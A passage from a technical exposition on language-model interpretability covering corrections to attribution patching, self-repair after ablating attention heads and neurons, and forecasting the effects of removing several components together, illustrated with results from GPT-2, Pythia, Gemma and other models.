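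$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\Phi,\qquad |\Phi|\le\frac{L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3}{6}.$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the component's activation, and $L_3$ limits how quickly $H$ changes between the original and patched values. The correction adds $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$ to the estimate and leaves only $\Phi$. The bound isn't a practical guarantee, because $L_3$ is unknown. When Zhang and Wang estimated it from three points along each patch, the bound held in 82% of cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B.

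They also define a reliability score,

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|},$$

which compares the missing second-order term with the estimate itself. Despite the name, a high score means an unreliable estimate. For the sender, the second-order term is 0.09 and the estimate is 0.01, so the score is 9. Adding the term gives exactly 0.1, because the relay's formula has no cubic part.

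The score works partly because $H$ covers everything between the component and the output. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function is much easier to compute, but it differed from the whole-network value by factors of 2 to 66, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. On attention heads and MLP neurons in Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

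The correction reduced the median error by 72% to 90% for attention heads and by 56% to 67% for neurons patched before their activation function. For neurons patched after it, the reduction was only 2% to 7%, because attribution patching was already fairly accurate there. The results are less consistent for the components with the largest true effects. The table shows the average error for the top five heads, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column is for a version that divides the patch into five smaller steps and corrects each one.

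| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

In the Pythia case, the patches are so large that the second-order term overshoots and a single correction more than doubles the error. On factual completion, no version of the correction helps much.

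### What the correction costs

A program can calculate $\delta^{\top}H\delta$ without storing $H$. It differentiates the gradient in the direction $\delta$, which gives the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$. This takes one forward and two backward passes. Zhang and Wang report that correcting every component on a prompt took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as attribution patching.

To reach that speed, they use one product for all components at once. For component $i$, such a product gives

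$$\tfrac12\sum_j\delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\delta_j,$$

where $H_{ij}$ contains the second derivatives with respect to components $i$ and $j$. Only the term with $j=i$ belongs to the effect of patching component $i$ alone. The others are interactions with the rest of the components, and they can be large. Excluding them takes a separate product for each component. That is hard to justify for a single component, since an exact patch needs only one forward pass and has no approximation error.

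### Do the remaining errors cancel?

When many estimated effects are added up, the sum of their errors matters more than the size of each error. Zhang and Wang measured how much these errors cancel in a workflow that corrects only components with a reliability score of at least 0.3. For the uncorrected components, they divided the absolute value of the sum of the second-order terms by the sum of the terms' absolute values. The ratio is 1 if all the terms have the same sign and 0 if they cancel completely.

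| Model | Components corrected | Ratio for the rest | Share of the total size on the larger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 7.0% | 0.641 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.9% | 0.429 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.0% | 0.197 | 60% |

The terms partly cancel, so a bound that adds their absolute values is too pessimistic. But treating them as independent would be too optimistic, because a hundred equal terms with random signs would give an average ratio of only about 0.08. The ratios describe only the second-order terms of separate patches, not higher-order errors or the effect of patching several components together.

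Another study found much less cancellation. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching for every attention head in two Qwen models on three tasks. After each head's error was averaged over 100 groups of prompts, the net error was 81% to 96% of the gross error. The difference may be because averaging removes errors that change sign between prompts, or because the study included the components with the largest errors.

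### Learning the error from a few exact patches

Errors that share a sign don't average out in a sum, but they are easier to correct. Zhang and colleagues patch a small sample of neurons exactly, take the median difference between the exact and estimated effects, and add it to every estimate they did not check. In each tested layer of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons, they used 64 exact patches for this sample and another 192 to replace the largest estimates. The average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time only to replace the largest estimates.

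The sample has to represent ordinary neurons. When the researchers instead calculated the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on the indirect object task in Gemma.

They also compared their method with the second-order correction, which two of them had developed. The table shows the indirect object results for Gemma-2-9B. The error is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute true effects. All the methods except those in the first and last rows check or correct roughly 256 neurons.

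| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches for the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| The same, with neurons ranked by AtP\* | 1.29% | 3.5 |
| Second-order correction | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Second-order correction in five steps | 1.31% | 169 |
| Exact patches and a learned shift | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patches for every neuron | 0 | 125 |

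Here the second-order correction was slower and less accurate than exact patching of about the same number of neurons, and the five-step version took longer than patching the whole layer exactly. The gap is partly due to the implementation, which ran exact patches in batches. Even with the largest effects known exactly, about 88% of the error remained, so most of it must come from thousands of small errors, which the shift reduces all at once. In another example, from GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error, so measuring those four exactly would be the better approach.

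A second version of the method learns a separate correction for each attention head from earlier prompts and applies it to the head's average effect on new ones. On factual completion, this reduced the error of these averages by 75% to 79%. On the indirect object task, it increased the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B, probably because the researchers had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimated effect was large. Corrections learned this way should be tested on new prompts before use.

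### Choosing a method

Exact patching is the best choice when there are few components, or when the forecast depends heavily on one of them. It is also safer for whole layers, since Kramár and colleagues expect gradients to be less accurate for large components. For thousands of neurons or heads, attribution patching is a good first pass. A limited number of exact patches is then best used to check the largest estimates and a representative sample of the rest. For a single prompt, AtP\* can help find components that cancellation has hidden.

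The second-order correction is useful in fewer cases. It makes sense when exact patching of all the doubtful components would take too long, one combined product can handle them together, and a test on some of them shows that the interactions are small. If the patches are large, the correction should use several steps. The reliability score can also show which components to patch exactly, although calculating it requires the same second-order term.

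All these methods estimate the effect of changing one component while the rest of the model is free to respond. Even exact estimates would leave out interactions between components that change together. For example, the function $a+b-ab$ equals 1 when both inputs are 1. Setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1, so each single effect is zero, but setting both to zero reduces the output to 0.

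## Why the remaining parts change when one is removed

Removing a component often reduces the output by less than the component was directly contributing. An exact patch measures the effect of changing one component, but it doesn't show why that effect differs from the component's direct contribution. A forecaster who knows what causes the difference may be able to predict it before removing anything.

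### Measuring self-repair

Self-repair is the loss expected from the direct contribution minus the loss that actually occurs. Let $D$ be the drop in the removed component's direct contribution to a logit or margin, and $H$ the observed drop in the same logit or margin. Then

$$\text{self-repair}=D-H.$$

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3, and this amount is the self-repair. If the logit falls by 0.7, self-repair is −0.2, because later components have lowered the logit by a further 0.2. If the logit rises by 0.1, self-repair is 0.6, which is more than the head was contributing.

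The total can combine several different responses. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) separate them for the indirect object task in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They zeroed ten heads in GPT-2 XL that attend to the right name, and the rest of the model made up 0.97 logits of the lost margin. Copy-suppression heads, similar to head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, supplied 0.32 logits by lowering the right name's logit less than before. All the other heads and MLPs together supplied 0.51, and the remaining 0.14 or so came from the final normalisation.

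### From the Hydra effect to ordinary text

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this phenomenon in *The Hydra Effect*, after the monster that grows new heads. They studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced one layer's output with the output it produced on each of 15 other prompts in turn, and recorded every layer's direct contribution to the most likely token before and after the replacement.

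After an ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more. In one example, ablating attention in layer 18 raised the contribution of attention in layer 20. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the model, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. They were most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line fitted to the direct contribution explained 92% of their variance. Almost all of the response there came from the MLPs.

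Wang and colleagues suggested that models learn to compensate for missing parts because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so there must be at least one other cause.

Rushing and Nanda then studied single heads on ordinary text in several model families. In Pythia-1B, they resample-ablated each head in turn on a million tokens of the model's training data. Many late heads showed self-repair on average, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. Some heads had large direct contributions that were almost useless for predicting the loss. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation, but they found two mechanisms that account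 for part of it.

### Rescaling by the final normalisation

The first mechanism is the rescaling described earlier, which needs no response from any later component. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the divisor enough to raise every other contribution by 2%. The remaining 14.5 grows by 0.29, which offsets more than half of the lost 0.5, so the logit drops by only 0.21. If the head also contributes 0.5 to a margin of 3 logits, the same rescaling adds back only 0.05, and the margin drops by 0.45.

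The divisor usually shrinks when a head is ablated, probably because a head with a large direct contribution tends to write in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda measured the divisor for head 11.2 of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct contribution was largest. It shrank on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Self-repair also occurred in the last layer of Pythia models, where only the normalisation can respond to an ablated head because attention and the MLP run in parallel.

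Across many layers and models, the rescaling made up about 30% of a head's direct contribution. Rushing and Nanda had to limit each token's share to between 0 and 100% to get a usable average, and present the figure only as a rough indication.

Normalisation also had a modest effect on margins in the indirect object task. In GPT-2 XL, it never compensated for more than 0.21 logits, however many heads Gupta and colleagues removed. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from GPT-2 small but kept the normalisation's divisors fixed, the backup heads still showed about 80% of their usual gain in importance, so most of the gain was a real change in what the model computed.

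### Neurons that oppose less

In the second mechanism, a later neuron normally subtracts part of what a head adds to a logit, and stops doing so when the head is removed. If the neuron normally subtracts 70% of the head's direct contribution, zeroing the head lowers the logit by only 30% of that contribution. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

After a head in the second-to-last layer of Pythia-160M was ablated, the last MLP layer repaired some of the loss. On most of the tokens with the strongest repair, the neuron that contributed most had been lowering the correct token's logit and now lowered it less. A few neurons can account for a large share of the repair. In Llama-7B, for one ablated head, the top neuron alone made up for at least 10% of the head's direct contribution on more than 40% of the tokens examined, although the layer has 11,008 neurons.

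The neurons responsible for the repair vary from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the layer's neurons change slightly in ways that mostly cancel. A list of the neurons responsible on one prompt may therefore be of little use on another.

### Replacing deletion with a dose

A deletion can't show whether a component switched on in response or had been opposing the removed one all along. McGrath and colleagues describe a simple example of each, in which a source normally outputs 1:

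| Source's output | Proportional opponent | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0 (deleted) | 0 | 1 |

Deleting the source raises either component's contribution by 1. Their responses differ only in the middle row, where the opponent's contribution has risen by 0.5 and the switch's by the full 1.

Ahmad and colleagues built their true-or-false experiment around such intermediate values. They call the one or two neurons whose signal they varied the core. It accounts for 53% to 57% of the four models' preference for the correct verdict. Each prompt $x$ has a partner $x'$ that differs only in the fact asserted, so that one is true and the other false. If the core's activation is $a(x)$ on the prompt and $a(x')$ on its partner, the researchers set it to

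$$a(\lambda)=m-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta,\qquad m=\frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2},\qquad \Delta=a(x')-a(x).$$

The number $\lambda$ is the dose. A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, −1 replaces it with the partner's value, and 0 sets it to the midpoint between the two.

To measure what a later neuron $r$ contributes at a given dose, they nest a second intervention inside the first:

1. Run the prompt with the core at dose $\lambda$ and record the margin in favour of the correct verdict.
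2. Run the partner prompt with its own core at the same dose, and save the activation of $r$.
3. Run the first prompt again with the core still at dose $\lambda$, but give $r$ the saved activation.

The neuron's contribution, $E_r(\lambda)$, is the drop in the margin between steps 1 and 3, including effects through later components. A positive value means $r$ supports the correct verdict. The same procedure works for single channels of attention heads and for other directions in the weights.

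### Counterweights and relays

The proposed law is a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

The first term is what $r$ contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict. This contribution can differ between true and false statements. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how $r$ responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call $r$ a counterweight if the slope is negative and a relay if it is positive. Of the 68 directions with clear slopes, 52 are counterweights and 16 are relays.

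The table compares the fitted line with the measured average for one counterweight from each model, on true statements. All figures are in logits.

| Model | Slope | Normal signal: line | Measured | Full reversal: line | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.73 | −1.06 | −1.42 | +0.40 | +0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.86 | −0.62 | −0.50 |
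| Mistral-7B | −0.40 | −0.80 | −0.77 | −0.01 | +0.02 |

On this account, the neuron in Mistral was already counteracting the core's signal, and that effect disappears as the signal reverses. The neuron doesn't take over when the core fails. The Gemma neuron fits less well, with an error of 0.36 logits at a point used to fit the line.

A counterweight can also support the correct answer. One direction in Mistral normally contributes about +0.22 and has a slope of −0.08, so setting the core to neutral raises the direction's contribution to about +0.30. A forecaster who lists only the negative contributions will therefore miss counterweights like this one.

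### How well the law holds

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The out-of-sample $R^2$, the share of variation in the new measurements that the lines explained, was 0.91 in Llama, 0.90 in Qwen, 0.80 in Gemma and 0.65 in Mistral. The measurements were averages over about 500 prompts at each dose, so these scores don't show how accurate the law is for a single prompt.

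The test doses also lie between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve might fit well. A quadratic curve through the three fitted points had about a sixth of the line's squared error, measured relative to the uncertainty of the data. So the response is slightly curved, but allowing for the curve changed the typical slope by less than 3%. Only ten of the 68 directions stayed close to their lines beyond full reversal.

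The slopes are partly predictable from the weights. The researchers compared the vector the core writes with the directions each later unit reads, and scored the alignment against 2,000 random units in the same layer. The score's rank correlation with the size of the slope was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The score doesn't give the slope's sign or its value in logits, so it is most useful for choosing which units to measure.

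The researchers also tested the law on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Changing the core can affect ten other heads in the published circuit, because they lie in later layers. Seven of them followed the law, all as counterweights. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, had a slope of −0.89, seven times the size of the next largest. The other negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved response, but it became nearly straight when the researchers changed 10.7 along with the core, so much of the curve evidently came from 10.7.

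Five of the seven are backup heads, and their slopes sum to only −0.31. When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, the direct contribution of all eight backup heads rose by 1.11 logits, from 0.57 to 1.68. The two experiments changed different heads and measured contributions differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the gap may mean that a constant slope explains only part of what backup heads do. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out components that respond only after an ablation.

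### Is self-repair still noisy?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair does have one explanation, and that some of the apparent noise comes from the ablations. Any replacement value $v$ for the core corresponds to a dose of

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta},$$

but the experimenter normally doesn't choose it. Suppose the core's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Zeroing the core then gives a dose of −1.5 on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal. On the false statement it gives +1.5, which strengthens the signal.

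Mean ablation gives a dose near zero on average, but the dose can be large for pairs whose two activations are close together. In GPT-2 small, it put head 9.6 outside the natural range of −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9. Resample ablation is roughly equally likely to change little or to reverse the signal, depending on whether the replacement comes from the same class of statement or the opposite one. The variance of the dose was between 1.35 and 2.48. If the line held at every dose, the contribution of a counterweight with a slope of −0.4 would have a standard deviation of 0.46 to 0.63 logits.

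This convincingly explains some of the variation between random replacements. It explains less about why self-repair varies so much from token to token in ordinary text, where different neurons respond on different prompts. Ahmad and colleagues studied one true-or-false question format at one position, and chose directions that promote or suppress words about truth. A unit could have a stable slope on those prompts and a different slope on others. The law is good evidence that much self-repair is opposition that was already there, but the earlier conclusion about noise still stands for ordinary text.

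The experiment also can't show how much normalisation matters after a deletion. In the three counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues checked, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change. But they had swapped the core's signal, which doesn't necessarily shorten the final vector the way a deletion usually does. For deletions, they recommend holding the normalisation fixed as a check.

### Larger models repair less of the same damage

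Gupta and colleagues measured how self-repair varies with model size across six Pythia models. In each model, they removed heads that attend to the right name until the expected loss was roughly 0.8 logits. They then repeated the removal while holding selected backup heads at their normal outputs, and again while also holding the copy-suppression heads at theirs. The table gives average losses in logits, where negative numbers mean the margin increased.

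| Parameters | Expected loss | Observed loss | Backups held | Both groups held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smallest models compensated for the whole loss, while the largest compensated for about a third of it. When neither group could respond, subtracting direct contributions predicted the loss fairly well in four of the six models. In the 2.8B model, the actual loss was twice the prediction, so the heads that were held fixed must also have been preventing damage elsewhere.

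One reason for the trend is that larger models had less suppression to release. The copy-suppression heads normally reduced the margin by 1.1 logits in the 410M model, but by only 0.2 in the 12B model. The backup heads are harder to explain, because all the responding heads in the 12B model together added only 0.07 logits, yet holding the selected backups fixed increased the loss by 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful responses partly cancel in larger models, but they haven't tested this.

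The trend also affects forecasts for compressed models. When the researchers stored the weights of these heads in 4 bits each, 55% of the lost direct contribution reached the output in the 410M model and 91% in the 12B model. All of these results come from the indirect object task, but they give good reason not to use a repair rate measured in a small model to forecast a large one.

### Correcting a forecast

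If the straight-line law holds, a forecaster can correct for self-repair in advance. Let $d$ be the source's direct contribution to the margin per unit of dose, and $\Gamma$ the combined slope of the later components' direct contributions. Ignoring normalisation, lowering the dose from 1 to $\lambda$ gives

$$D=d(1-\lambda),\qquad H=(d+\Gamma)(1-\lambda),\qquad D-H=-\Gamma(1-\lambda).$$

Suppose $d=2$ and $\Gamma=-1.4$. Setting the source to neutral removes 2 logits of direct contribution but lowers the margin by only 0.6. An ablation would therefore rank this source below another with a direct contribution of 0.8 and no counterweights. The same slope of 0.6 also makes the margin less variable in the intact model. If the source's dose varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, compared with 1 logit without the counterweights.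 Relays make the margin more variable and cause an ablation to lower it further.

Cancellation magnifies errors here too. If the true $\Gamma$ is 10% smaller in magnitude than the estimate, the loss is 0.74 instead of 0.6, and if it is 10% larger, the loss is 0.46.

It would also be wrong to use the sum of the slopes that Ahmad and colleagues report as $\Gamma$. Each slope measures a unit's total effect, so if one counterweight acts through another, the sum counts part of the response twice. Measuring the margin itself with the source at two or more doses is safer and gives $d+\Gamma$ directly. This saves no work for a single planned ablation, since one could simply run it. But one can use the same measurements to predict many other changes to that source, such as a partial weakening or a different replacement value, provided the dose stays in the natural range and the prompts are of the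 same kind.

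## Forecasting the removal of several parts at once

Knowing how the margin responds to one source lets us forecast only changes to that source. Pruning a model, or disabling a group of heads to suppress a behaviour, changes several parts at once, and those parts may depend on or compensate for each other. The simplest forecast adds up the effects of removing each part separately. This often works well, but in the cases below it is too low by a factor of about two for one set of parts and too high by a factor of more than six for another.

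### Start with the sum

Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, recommends starting with the cheapest measurements and adding complexity only when a test shows that it is needed. For joint removals, this gives the following procedure:

1. Fix the kind of ablation, the prompts and the quantity to forecast, and measure the effect of removing each component alone. (Gradient estimates can replace exact measurements here, with the errors described earlier.)
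2. Add up these effects for each set of interest.
3. Remove some of the sets and compare the measured effects with the sums.
4. If the sums are wrong in a regular way, such as being 20% too high everywhere, multiply them by a correction factor or fit a linear model to the joint removals.
5. If the remaining errors are clearly larger than the measurement noise, add terms for the pairs of components that cause them.
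6. Test each fitted version on sets that played no part in the fitting.

The last step guards against fitting noise. For ten components, a model with one adjustable number for each single effect and each pair has 55 numbers (10 + 45). It can match 55 joint removals perfectly and still be badly wrong about the next one.

### Interactions

Let $E(S)$ be the drop in the margin when someone removes the set of components $S$. The interaction of two components is the part of their joint effect that the single effects miss:

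$$I(i,j)=E(\{i,j\})-E(i)-E(j).$$

A third-order interaction is what remains of a joint effect after allowing for the three single effects and the three pairs. In general,

$$I(T)=\sum_{R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}E(R),\qquad E(S)=\sum_{\emptyset\neq T\subseteq S} I(T),$$

where $|T|$ is the number of components in $T$, $E(\emptyset)=0$, and the interaction of a single component is just its own effect. The second equation is exact for any model, but it has 1,023 terms for a set of ten components. It only saves work if most of them are small.

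The table shows two hypothetical pairs. In each case, the rest of the model contributes 1 logit to a margin of 3. In the first pair, A contributes the other 2 logits, and B contributes nothing unless A is removed, in which case B contributes 1.6. In the second pair, B contributes the other 2 logits, but only if it receives A's output.

| | B is a backup for A | B passes on A's output |
|---|---|---|
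| Margin without A | 2.6 | 1 |
| Margin without B | 3 | 1 |
| Margin without either | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the single effects | 0.4 | 4 |
| Joint effect | 2 | 2 |
| Interaction | +1.6 | −2 |

Both errors arise because removing A alone changes B's output. A's single effect therefore includes B's response, which can't occur when B is removed too. If that response softened the loss, as with the backup, removing both does more damage than the sum of the single effects predicts. If the response was part of the loss, the sum counts that part twice. This can happen even in a linear model, because B's output could be a straight-line function of A's in both examples.

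### Name movers and their backups

Gong and colleagues removed attention heads from GPT-2 small by setting their outputs to zero. On the indirect object task, where the intact model's margin was 2.57 logits, they compared the sum of the effects of removing each head separately with the effect of removing the same heads together.

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
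| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

A random set of the same size was roughly additive, so the error depends on which heads the set contains rather than how many. Testing the two groups separately would have been misleading, because within each group the sum is slightly too high. The interaction between the groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72 logits, more than half of the joint effect. Either group can largely make up for the loss of the other, so removing just one has little effect. The first column of the previous table shows the same pattern on a smaller scale.

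### Repeated layers

The opposite error occurs in Accordion, a language model described by Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping*. It has 24 layers, and each of layers 7 to 18 can run twice in succession with the same weights. The second run adds another output to the residual stream. The researchers removed this second output from selected layers, kept the first, and measured the increase in the model's prediction loss. The table gives the increases in thousandths of a nat per token. (An increase of one nat would mean that the probability of the correct token had fallen by a factor of $e$.)

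| Layers whose repetition is removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Joint effect as a share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 | 24.65 | 8.07 | 33% |
| 10, 11, 12 | 19.79 | 3.61 | 18% |
| 13, 14, 15 | 8.00 | 1.23 | 15% |
| 16, 17, 18 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 29% |
| 7, 11, 15 | 16.32 | 16.49 | 101% |
| 8, 12, 16 | 15.27 | 15.81 | 103% |
| 9, 13, 17 | 12.15 | 12.19 | 100% |
| 10, 14, 18 | 9.56 | 9.13 | 96% |

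For adjacent layers, the single effects evidently overlap, so adding them counts much of the same damage several times. Removing more repetitions sometimes even does less harm. Removing only layer 10's repetition causes damage of 7.28, about twice as much as removing those of layers 10, 11 and 12 together. This is probably because the second runs of layers 11 and 12 depend on layer 10's second output. Without it, they would work from an unfamiliar input and do some harm, which removing their outputs as well would prevent.

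Training may contribute to the pattern. Accordion was trained to run with 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12 repetitions, always starting from layer 7. Removing all twelve therefore leaves a configuration used in training, and the effect is 13.4, although the single effects add up to about 53. Removing only the repetitions of layers 8 and 11 has a larger effect, 16.6. But training can't be the whole explanation, because the model was never trained with only the repetitions of layers 10 to 12 missing, and the joint effect of removing them is still only 18% of the sum of their single effects.

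Zhang and colleagues warn that the adjacent and spaced groups contain different layers, so the comparison doesn't show that distance causes the difference. Their tests of pairs support the warning, because adjacent pairs also differed widely. The joint effect was 47% of the sum of the separate effects for layers 10 and 11, but 97% for layers 9 and 10. A better clue may be whether a layer's second output points against the next layer's first output, as it does for layers 7, 8, 10 and 11 (cosines of −0.45 to −0.38). Of the five adjacent pairs tested, the three that start with one of these layers had the lowest ratios (47%, 52% and 77%, against 87% and 97% for the others), but five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

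### Why measurements on the intact model can miss a backup

A forecaster would like to know in advance which components will become important after a removal. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring each component on its own in the intact model may not be enough. Their proof constructs a model with a main path, a backup $b$ and an irrelevant component $n$. In terms of the margin, it is

$$\text{margin}=c+w\,\bigl[q+(1-q)\,b\bigr],$$

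where $c$ and $w$ are constants, $q$ is 1 when the main path is present and 0 when it is not, and $b$ and $n$ both normally equal 1. While $q=1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever $b$ is. The backup and the irrelevant component therefore have the same activation, the same gradient (zero) and the same removal effect (also zero). Any score computed from these three quantities must rate them equally. Once the main path is gone, removing $b$ costs $w$, and removing $n$ still costs nothing.

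The proof shows only that such scores can fail. Real backups are rarely completely dormant, and the individual effects of the eight in GPT-2 small add up to 0.37. The proof also doesn't cover scores that compare components with each other. One such score ranks heads by how closely the size of their output follows that of the name movers in the intact model, and it identified the backups almost as well as the researchers' own method.

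That method is conditional co-ablation. The user supplies a set $S$, such as the name movers, and the method measures each remaining component $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once with $S$ already removed. If $z_M$ is the list of logits after removing the set $M$, the score is

$$\text{growth}(u)=\mathcal E\bigl(z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}}\bigr)-\mathcal E\bigl(z_\emptyset-z_{\{u\}}\bigr).$$

Here $\mathcal E$ measures the size of a change in the logits as the variance of that change across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. A component that matters equally in both states scores zero, however important it is.

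The comparison captures interactions of every order. For the margin, the change in the effect of $u$ is

$$\bigl[E(S\cup\{u\})-E(S)\bigr]-E(u)=\sum_{\emptyset\neq R\subseteq S} I(R\cup\{u\}),$$

and the same identity holds for each logit. With three name movers and 141 other heads, this takes 283 evaluations in addition to the intact run. Measuring only the pairwise interactions with the name movers would take 567.

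On the indirect object task, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation and 76% for effects measured only after the removal, without subtracting the intact effect. The method's top eight heads included four of the eight known backups. Removing sets of three other heads that did similar damage lowered the 94% to about 40%, so the method depends on choosing the right set.

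The score provides only a ranking, not a forecast in logits, but measuring the margin in the same two states can improve the forecast. On average, removing one backup head lowered the margin by 0.046 logits in the intact model and by 0.102 logits after the name movers were removed. Adding eight of the larger effects to the name movers' joint effect gives 0.28 + 8 × 0.102 = 1.10 logits. The measured loss was 1.30 and the original sum was 0.67, so this removes about two thirds of the error. The remaining error comes from interactions among the backups.

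Evidence from other settings is weaker. Across twelve tests, which covered four groups of heads with three sets of prompts each, the rank correlation between growth and measured repair was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.12.

### Interactions inside a single patch

Even the effect of patching one component contains an interaction, between that component and the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show this by comparing noising and denoising. If $Y(x,M(x'))$ is the margin on the original prompt $x$ when component $M$ has its activation from the altered prompt $x'$, then

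$$\underbrace{Y(x)-Y(x,M(x'))}_{\text{noising effect}}=\underbrace{Y(x',M(x))-Y(x')}_{\text{denoising effect}}+\text{INT}.$$

For name mover 9.9, the denoising effect was 2.58 logits and the noising effect was 0.29, so the interaction (INT) was −2.28. A forecast of removals from the intact model should use the noising effect, because the denoising effect measures what the head does when everything around it comes from the altered prompt.

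Noising effects still don't add up exactly when the experimenter patches several components. For a set $C$,

$$E(C)=\sum_{M\in C}\text{denoising}(M)+\sum_{M\in C}\text{INT}(M)+\sum_{T\subseteq C,\;|T|\ge2} I(T).$$

Patching one component at a time in both directions gives the first two sums. Only joint patches can give the third.

The size of INT depends on how much the patch changes. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

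$$\text{INT}=\delta_M^{\top}\bar H\,\delta_B,$$

where $\bar H$ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the margin over the region between the prompts. INT is zero if either change is zero or if the later computation is linear in that region. In six heads of GPT-2 small, it grew roughly in proportion to how far the researchers moved the head's output. It also matters how similar the prompts are. In a task where the two prompts differ in one word's grammatical number, noising and denoising ranked heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. In the indirect object task the correlation was 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the two names, and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names.

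The same algebra applies to two heads in one layer, since neither feeds the other. Halving both changes cuts their interaction to roughly a quarter but their individual effects only to about half, so the sum of those effects is a more accurate forecast of the joint effect when the changes are small. But when one component feeds another, the part of the first component's effect that passes through the second shrinks only in proportion to the change, so the sum can have the same relative error for a small patch as for a large one.

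### When removing more heads does less damage

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also patched whole groups of heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of indirect-object sentences. The replacement outputs came from sentences with three unrelated names.

| Heads patched | Average drop in the margin |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the published circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| Sum of the two | 6.19 |
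| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

On 860 of the 1,000 pairs, patching every head did less damage than patching the circuit alone. The other heads help while the circuit is intact, but once the circuit is patched they push the margin towards the wrong name, so patching them too raises the margin by about 1.1 logits. The damage from removing fewer parts is therefore not a safe lower limit for the damage from removing more.

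Some interactions between individual heads were negative and others were positive. S-inhibition heads rely on earlier heads that detect the repeated name. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of these earlier heads had a negative interaction, as in the example where B passes on A's output. Backup head 10.2 behaved like the other example, with its effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31 logits once the name movers were removed. But three other heads from the published list of backups hardly changed, with interactions of at most 0.02 logits. A head's published role is therefore not enough to predict its interactions.

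### What single patches leave undetermined

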